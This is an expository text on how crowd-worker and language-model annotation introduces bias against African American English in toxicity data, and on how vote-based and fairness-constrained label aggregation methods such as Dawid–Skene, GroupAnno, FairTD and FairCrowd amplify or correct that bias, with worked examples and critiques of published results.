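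The translations may account for some of this. In earlier tests, AAE speakers rated the naturalness of text produced by some of the same rules at about 3 out of 5. Mire and colleagues also used the models to score 2,365 pairs of real AAE texts and standard English versions written by people. Six models scored the standard English higher, nine scored the AAE higher, and two showed no significant difference. These texts had no prompts, so they were a less realistic test of a reward model, but the results do not suggest a general bias against AAE.

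Biased choices by workers are only one possible reason a model handles a dialect badly. A model can also do so because it has seen few examples of the dialect, even if workers judged those examples fairly. Mire and colleagues found little African American English in the data used to train reward models.

Yang (2026, *The Dialect Tax*) found that reward models scored words exclusive to AAE higher than words exclusive to standard English when the words appeared in isolation. In full reasoning problems, the models tended to penalise AAE, but the penalty varied with the task and the model. Yang also found differences in how language models learned from the two dialects before any training on people's preferences, so correcting workers' labels would probably not remove the whole problem.

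### AAE in labels from language models

Replacing crowd workers with a language model may still produce labels that are biased against AAE. Törnberg's *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which have since been replaced by newer versions. Each model labelled 20 short messages, written in both AAE and standard English with the same meaning. Eighteen of the 19 labelled the AAE versions toxic more often, and the average difference across all 19 was 9 percentage points. All 19 also labelled the AAE versions angry more often, by 15 points on average.

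The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all judged the same 20 pairs and a few unusual messages could have affected most of the models' results. But the paired design rules out the explanation that the AAE messages were more insulting to begin with.

Törnberg argues that the usual check, comparing a model's labels with a small sample of human labels, is unlikely to reveal this kind of bias. The sample might contain few AAE posts, and the people who labelled it might share the bias. Before using the model to label a dataset, a builder could instead give it harmless messages in both dialects and compare how often it flags each version.

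## When combining labels dilutes bias and when it adds up

Dataset builders usually combine several workers' labels for each post, most often by majority vote, and expect the mistakes to cancel out. Voting cancels a mistake that only a minority of workers would make on a given post. If most workers would make it, voting makes it more common, and adding workers makes it more common still. Other methods weight the workers or adjust the combined labels until the groups match, but they often need information that isn't in the labels.

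### What a vote does to a shared misreading

Suppose each worker flags 10% of harmless non-AAE posts and a larger share of harmless AAE posts, and that workers err independently. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the two false positive rates after a majority vote.

| Chance that a worker flags a harmless AAE post | 1 worker | 3 workers | 5 workers | 11 workers | 25 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
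| 30% | 20 | 19 | 15 | 8 | 2 |
| 45% | 35 | 40 | 40 | 37 | 31 |
| 60% | 50 | 62 | 67 | 75 | 85 |

If each worker has a 30% chance of mislabelling a harmless AAE post, majority voting dilutes the bias, but using three workers per post barely helps. At 45%, the gap in error rates between AAE posts and other posts grows before it shrinks as workers are added, because a vote among a few workers removes mistakes on the other posts faster than on AAE posts. At 60%, the majority is usually wrong about harmless AAE posts, and the gap approaches 100 points as the number of workers grows.

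Some real AAE posts are easier to misread than others. With many workers, a majority vote would correctly label the posts that most workers understand and mislabel the ones that most misread. So a worker pool with a modest average bias can still produce combined labels that are consistently wrong about a particular AAE construction.

### How many competent workers a vote needs

Singer and colleagues prove a general version of this result for the demographic parity gap. If enough workers are competent, the combined label's gap approaches the reference label's gap as the number of workers grows. Voting removes the workers' errors but keeps any gap already in the reference labels.

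A competent worker here is right with a probability of at least 1/2 + ε, where ε is the worker's margin over chance. If all the other workers may be fully adversarial, meaning always wrong, the vote needs:

competent share > 1 / (1 + 2ε)

A majority vote among many workers is reliable only if their average accuracy is above 1/2. If a share g of the workers is right with probability 1/2 + ε and the rest are always wrong, the average accuracy is g(1/2 + ε). Workers who are right 80% of the time must therefore make up more than 62.5% of the pool. The required share is about 83% if they are right 60% of the time, and about 53% if they are right 95% of the time.

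A worker who labels most posts correctly may still mislabel nearly every post that uses an AAE construction they don't know. The theorem accounts for this by requiring competent workers to beat chance on every kind of post. Suppose 40% of workers always misread "I saw his ass yesterday" and similar posts, and the other 60% label them correctly 80% of the time. Average accuracy on these posts is 48%, so a large enough vote will get almost all of them wrong, even if the same workers are excellent on everything else.

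The requirement is easier to meet if the remaining workers are sometimes right. If they label correctly 30% of the time, competent workers with 80% accuracy need to make up only 40% of the pool.

Singer and colleagues also prove that the difference between the combined gap and the reference gap shrinks exponentially as the number of workers grows. The guarantee is loose for small crowds. For 11 independent workers who are each right 80% of the time, it puts the combined gap within about 17 points of the reference gap, while a direct calculation puts it within 2.3 points.

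### A limit on the majority's gap

With only a few workers, the workers' own parity gaps provide another limit. For R workers, let l be the share of a group's posts that a worker labels offensive. V is the sum of l(1 − l) over the workers, calculated for each group, and the smaller of the two values goes into the formula:

majority's gap ≤ 0.4688 × (sum of the workers' gaps) / √V

If five independent workers each label 55% of one group's posts and 45% of the other's as offensive, each has a gap of 0.10. A majority of the five labels 59.3% of the first group's posts and 40.7% of the second's as offensive, so the combined gap is about 0.19. V is 5 × 0.55 × 0.45, or about 1.24, and the limit is 0.4688 × 0.50 / 1.11, or about 0.21. The next table repeats the calculation for crowds of other sizes.

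| Workers | 1 | 3 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's gap (points) | 10 | 15 | 19 | 27 | 39 | 69 |
| Limit from the formula (points) | 9 | 16 | 21 | 31 | 47 | 95 |

The first column shows a small error in the published formula, since one worker with a gap of 10 points can't have a limit of 9. The proof leaves one worker out of V, and doing the same in the formula raises the limit for five workers to about 0.24.

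Singer and colleagues call the majority vote a "bias accumulator" in small crowds. That description fits workers whose gaps favour the same group. If half the workers favour one group and half the other, their gaps can cancel out in the vote, but the formula still adds up the sizes of the gaps.

The limit also depends on workers labelling independently within each group, which real workers don't do. Suppose each of the five workers flags 60% of the posts in each group. In one group they all flag the same posts, so the majority vote flags 60%. In the other, exactly three of the five flag each post, so the majority vote flags 100%. The majority vote then has a 40-point gap between the groups, although no individual worker has one. This case is extreme, but a milder version could arise whenever one group's posts are more ambiguous than the other's.

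Singer and colleagues report that a majority vote of fewer than 15 workers also amplified bias in a simulation. This result is hard to interpret because half the posts in each group were offensive and each simulated worker was equally accurate on offensive and harmless posts. Each worker would therefore be expected to flag half the posts in either group, and so would a majority vote of an odd number of workers. Sampling noise and ties, which count as offensive, could have produced the gaps.

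### Why the worst-case labeller can look better than the vote

The worst-case labeller test keeps only one worker's label for each post, so it can't show how a majority vote amplifies a bias that workers share. In the example with five identical workers, any of them could be the worst-case labeller, and the test would measure a gap of 10 points, while the majority vote has a gap of 19.

Despite its name, the test therefore doesn't give an upper limit on the bias of the combined labels. The worst label does limit the bias of the majority vote, but here that limit is 96 points. A builder who plans to use a majority vote has to measure its gap directly.

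### Weighting workers by their error patterns

A majority vote counts a careless worker as much as a careful one. The Dawid–Skene method, which dates from 1979, instead estimates how often each worker flags offensive posts and how often each flags harmless ones. It then combines the labels by multiplying odds:

odds that a post is offensive = prior odds × the product, over all its workers, of P(worker's label | offensive) / P(worker's label | harmless)

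Suppose two strict workers flag a post as offensive and a careful worker does not, so a majority vote would label it offensive. All three catch 90% of offensive posts, but the strict workers also flag 60% of harmless ones, compared with 10% for the careful worker. Each strict worker's flag multiplies the odds that the post is offensive by only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. The careful worker's "non-offensive" label multiplies them by 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. If the odds start even, they end at 0.25, which is a 20% chance that the post is offensive.

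The method doesn't need reference labels. It starts from a guess, often the majority vote, and estimates each worker's error pattern as if the guess were correct. It uses those patterns to calculate new labels and repeats both steps until the results barely change.

A method that assigns each worker a single error pattern can hide a bias against AAE. Suppose a worker flags 50% of harmless AAE posts and 2% of other harmless posts, and a fifth of the harmless posts are in AAE. The worker's overall false positive rate is then about 12%, which looks low. If the worker also catches 90% of offensive posts, the method multiplies the odds that a post is offensive by about 8 when this worker flags it. For AAE posts, where the worker's flags are weak evidence, the correct multiplier would be 1.8.

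Singer and colleagues estimate a separate pattern for each group of posts, which would solve this problem if reference labels were available. They prove that weighting by the true patterns needs much weaker conditions than a majority vote, because even the labels of a worker who is always wrong are useful once they are reversed. Without reference labels, though, the starting guess may contain the bias. If most workers misread a construction, the method will rate the AAE speaker as often missing offensive posts, and will give that person's labels less weight or even reverse them.

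### Bias shared by groups of workers

Estimating an error pattern takes many labels, and most workers supply few. Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, try to fill the gap with workers' demographics. Their model, GroupAnno, expects a worker's accuracy on offensive posts to be:

overall average + gender effect + age effect + education effect + language effect + individual remainder

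GroupAnno uses the same equation for harmless posts. Its estimate for a new worker starts at the average for people with the same traits and moves towards the worker's own record as labels come in. It estimates the error patterns and trains a classifier at the same time.

Liu and colleagues used three sets of labels for Wikipedia comments. The table gives the percentage of comments each group of workers flagged, counting only comments that both groups in the comparison labelled.

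| Workers compared | Personal attack | Aggression | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native and non-native English speakers | 20.0 and 14.4 | 23.2 and 16.1 | 16.9 and 11.8 |
| Women and men | 18.7 and 16.0 | 21.4 and 17.7 | 16.4 and 12.1 |
| Over 30 and under 30 | 18.5 and 15.8 | 20.9 and 17.8 | 15.1 and 12.5 |
| Without and with a bachelor's degree | 17.6 and 15.8 | 20.3 and 17.6 | 15.2 and 12.6 |

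Native speakers and less educated workers flagged more comments as personal attacks, which supports the likely explanation for Al Kuwatly and colleagues' results.

Liu and colleagues also scored each worker against the majority vote. Age had a significant effect in all three datasets, while education had no significant effect in any of them. Gender and language had significant effects on most of the measures, but the effects are all small. If the roughly 4,300 workers in the toxicity data split evenly by age, the published figures imply that the two age groups differed by about 5 percentage points in the share of toxic comments they caught.

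In the experiments, nearly all the improvement came from modelling individual workers. On toxicity, a classifier trained on majority votes had an F1 of 43.0. Learning from Crowds, a method that estimates each worker's two error rates but ignores demographics, scored 83.9, and GroupAnno, which includes demographics, scored 84.2. Including demographics therefore added 0.3 points on toxicity. It also added 0.3 on personal attacks and 1.1 on aggression.

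The majority-voting classifier's score is suspiciously low. It was right on only 79% of comments, in a dataset where workers flagged well under 20%. A classifier that never flagged anything would probably have done better, which suggests a problem with how Liu and colleagues trained this one.

GroupAnno also models who the worker is but not who wrote the post, so it can learn that younger workers flag less overall, but not that a group of workers over-flags AAE in particular.

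### Removing unfair workers

A platform could drop biased workers instead of reweighting them. Lazier and colleagues tested this on the Jigsaw comments and on predictions of whether criminal defendants would reoffend. They called a worker unfair if the worker's parity gap or equalized odds difference exceeded a threshold, and varied the threshold from 0 to 1. Even at a threshold of 0.2, unfair workers outnumbered fair ones on a large proportion of items.

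This count probably exaggerates the problem on Jigsaw, because the reference rates seem so unequal that even a perfect worker would count as unfair by the parity gap. The equalized odds difference avoids this, but it is unreliable for workers who labelled few items.

When Lazier and colleagues removed the unfair workers, the combined labels became less accurate and some items had no workers left. They conclude that many of the removed workers were accurate, which fits their finding that workers can be both accurate and unfair. However, removing workers at random would also have lowered accuracy, because fewer people would have voted on each item. If workers are right 80% of the time, a majority vote among five workers is right 94% of the time, and among three, 90%. Singer and colleagues report a median of four labels per comment in their Jigsaw sample. If half the workers were removed at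 random, about 6% of comments with four labels would lose all of them, and if 70% were removed, 24% would.

### Three ways of combining the same labels

Lazier and colleagues then compared majority vote, Dawid–Skene and Learning from Crowds. All figures in the table are percentages or percentage points.

| Dataset and method | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, majority vote | 65.8 | 16.6 | 12.0 |
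| Reoffending, Dawid–Skene | 66.3 | 18.3 | 13.6 |
| Reoffending, Learning from Crowds | 66.4 | 18.4 | 14.2 |
| Jigsaw, majority vote | 92 | 60.7 | 1.6 |
| Jigsaw, Dawid–Skene | 93 | 63.6 | 5.1 |
| Jigsaw, Learning from Crowds | 95 | 64.0 | 6.0 |

The weighted methods were slightly more accurate in both datasets, but their error rates also differed slightly more between the groups. This is to be expected from methods that reward accuracy without accounting for whose posts are still mislabelled, although the differences are small enough that chance may explain some of them.

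Each Jigsaw comment's toxicity score is the share of workers who called it toxic (*A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset*, 2023), and the usual cut-off is 0.5 (Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*). The reference label is therefore close to a majority vote, so if most workers misread a comment, their mistake would count as correct. This may also be why a plain majority vote beat the weighted methods on Jigsaw in Singer and colleagues' tests, though they attribute the result to reliable workers and short records.

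Lazier and colleagues also trained classifiers on the combined labels and on the reference labels. The classifiers trained on combined labels were 4 to 6 points less accurate on Jigsaw and 3 to 8 points less accurate on reoffending. The most accurate labels did not always produce the best classifier. On Jigsaw, for example, a random forest's accuracy fell by 6.2 points with the Learning from Crowds labels and by 5.4 points with majority votes.

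They report that the combined labels also made the classifiers less fair, but the direction of the difference is unclear. For accuracy, they subtract the result for combined labels from the result for reference labels, and they say they did the same for the fairness measures. The fairness differences are all positive, between 0.01 and 0.09, which would mean the classifiers trained on reference labels had the larger fairness gaps. They write the opposite in the text, so they may have reversed the subtraction there.

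### Building a parity limit into the labels

Other methods set a maximum parity gap and change the labels to meet it. Li, Sun and Wang (2020) developed three such methods in *Towards Fair Truth Discovery from Biased Crowdsourced Answers*. Pre-TD corrects workers' answers before combining them, FairTD corrects them while combining them, and Post-TD changes the combined labels.

FairTD assumes that each label is a sum:

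worker's label = true label + worker's bias for that group + random noise

If FairTD estimates that a worker's labels run 0.2 too high on AAE posts, it can subtract 0.2, so that a flag counts as 0.8 and a "non-offensive" label as −0.2. It corrects the labels of workers who break the parity limit, then averages the labels, giving more weight to less noisy workers. It repeats these steps until the combined labels meet the limit and the estimates stabilise. Li, Sun and Wang found FairTD the most accurate of their three methods. In some settings, it was more accurate than combining labels without a parity limit, because it also removed some poor answers.

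Lazier and colleagues compared FairTD with two methods that don't change the labels but make the classifier fairer during training. FairTD often matched or beat the better one. Singer and colleagues object that the model assumes bell-shaped noise, although the labels can only be 0 or 1, and that nobody has proved the procedure always finishes. When they ran it on 5,000 Jigsaw comments, it had not finished after 30 hours. Lazier and colleagues report FairTD results on Jigsaw, so they may have used a smaller sample or different settings.

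Singer and colleagues' own method, FairCrowd, works on the output of any combining method that gives each post a probability of being offensive. Normally, a post counts as offensive if its probability is above 1/2. FairCrowd uses a different threshold for each group:

threshold for the group flagged more often = 1/2 + β / (2 × that group's share of posts)

threshold for the other group = 1/2 − β / (2 × that group's share of posts)

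It picks the smallest β that brings the parity gap within the limit, so it changes the labels on which the workers were most divided. If the probabilities are right, no other rule that meets the limit makes fewer errors. Wrong probabilities may make the labels less accurate, but the labels will still meet the limit.

With few workers, many posts have exactly the same probability, and FairCrowd has to choose among them at random. In the example with five workers, the majority's gap is 18.6 points. To cut it to 5 points, FairCrowd would relabel as non-offensive about 40% of the first group's posts that exactly three workers flagged. Two posts with identical votes could get different labels, which a platform might find hard to justify to the people who wrote them.

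FairCrowd took less than two seconds on Jigsaw and had higher F1 scores than Post-TD, especially under strict limits. All the Jigsaw F1 scores that Singer and colleagues report lie between roughly 0.92 and 0.99, so both methods kept most of the accuracy. On the reoffending data, FairCrowd applied to a majority vote did at least as well as FairTD. The results were less clear on Measuring Hate Speech, Kennedy and colleagues' corpus, where scores varied more between test samples. Singer and colleagues describe FairCrowd only as competitive with Post-TD on that corpus.

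### A Jigsaw gap of 61 points or 6

The two studies report different sizes for the Jigsaw gap. Lazier and colleagues report a gap of 61 points for the majority vote. Singer and colleagues' graph shows gaps of about 1 to 6 points, even when they allowed FairCrowd to leave a gap of 8.

The studies may have compared different groups. Singer and colleagues separate comments that mention a discriminated group from the rest, while Lazier and colleagues do not define their groups. If Lazier and colleagues grouped comments by another of the dataset's labels, such as hate, a very large gap in toxicity would be unsurprising. But Singer and colleagues thank Lazier for sharing some of the code, which makes it more likely that the groups were the same.

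The samples may also have differed. The accuracy and error rates that Lazier and colleagues report for the majority vote are possible only if at least one in six of their 14,000 comments was toxic. In the full dataset, 8% of comments are toxic, so they would need to have selected a more toxic sample.

A third possibility is that Lazier and colleagues swapped the equalized odds and parity columns in their Jigsaw results. Their equalized odds differences for the three methods are 1.6, 5.1 and 6.0 points, almost exactly the range of the parity gaps in Singer and colleagues' graph. Their reoffending results don't need this correction, because the parity gap of about 17 points roughly matches the largest gaps Singer and colleagues show for that dataset.

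The results for individual workers are evidence against the columns being swapped, because the accurate Jigsaw workers' large parity gaps are much easier to explain if the reference rates are far apart. If the columns are swapped, the majority vote no longer shows that the reference rates differ, and these gaps would need another explanation, such as short records. Only the original code or data could show whether the columns are swapped.

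### When equal rates make the labels wrong

Forcing the groups' rates together corrects the labels only if the true rates are similar. If the true rates differ by more than the limit, correct labels would violate the limit, so some of the changed labels must be wrong.

Singer and colleagues give an example in which a worker who treats two groups the same still flags one group's posts more often. Three quarters of the first group's posts have a certain feature, compared with one quarter of the second's. The worker flags 80% of posts with the feature and 20% of posts without it, whichever group they come from, and so flags 65% of the first group's posts and 35% of the second's. If the feature is an insult, closing this 30-point gap would mean letting more insults pass in the first group or flagging more posts without insults in the second.

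True rates probably differ in some of the data researchers have used to test these methods. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) reports that the share of toxic comments in the Jigsaw data varies with the identity a comment mentions. In the Measuring Hate Speech data, Singer and colleagues compared comments that target a gender group with all other comments. Hate speech needs a target, so it is probably more common in the first set, and making the rates equal could mean relabelling real abuse of women as harmless.

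Even if the true rates are equal, a method can close the gap by changing the wrong labels. Suppose five workers label 100 AAE posts. All five wrongly flag ten harmless posts because they don't know an AAE construction used in them, and three of the five correctly flag ten veiled insults. If the parity limit requires ten fewer offensive labels, FairCrowd will remove them from the insults, where the vote was closest. The ten harmless posts will still be labelled offensive, even though the parity gap will no longer show any bias.

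Limiting the difference in errors avoids both problems, but it requires trusted labels for at least some posts. Goel and Faltings (2019), in *Crowdsourcing with Fairness, Diversity and Budget Constraints*, take this approach when collecting labels, maximising expected accuracy while requiring the errors to meet a chosen standard of fairness. For AAE, the natural standard would be equal false positive rates, measured on harmless posts checked by people who know the dialect.
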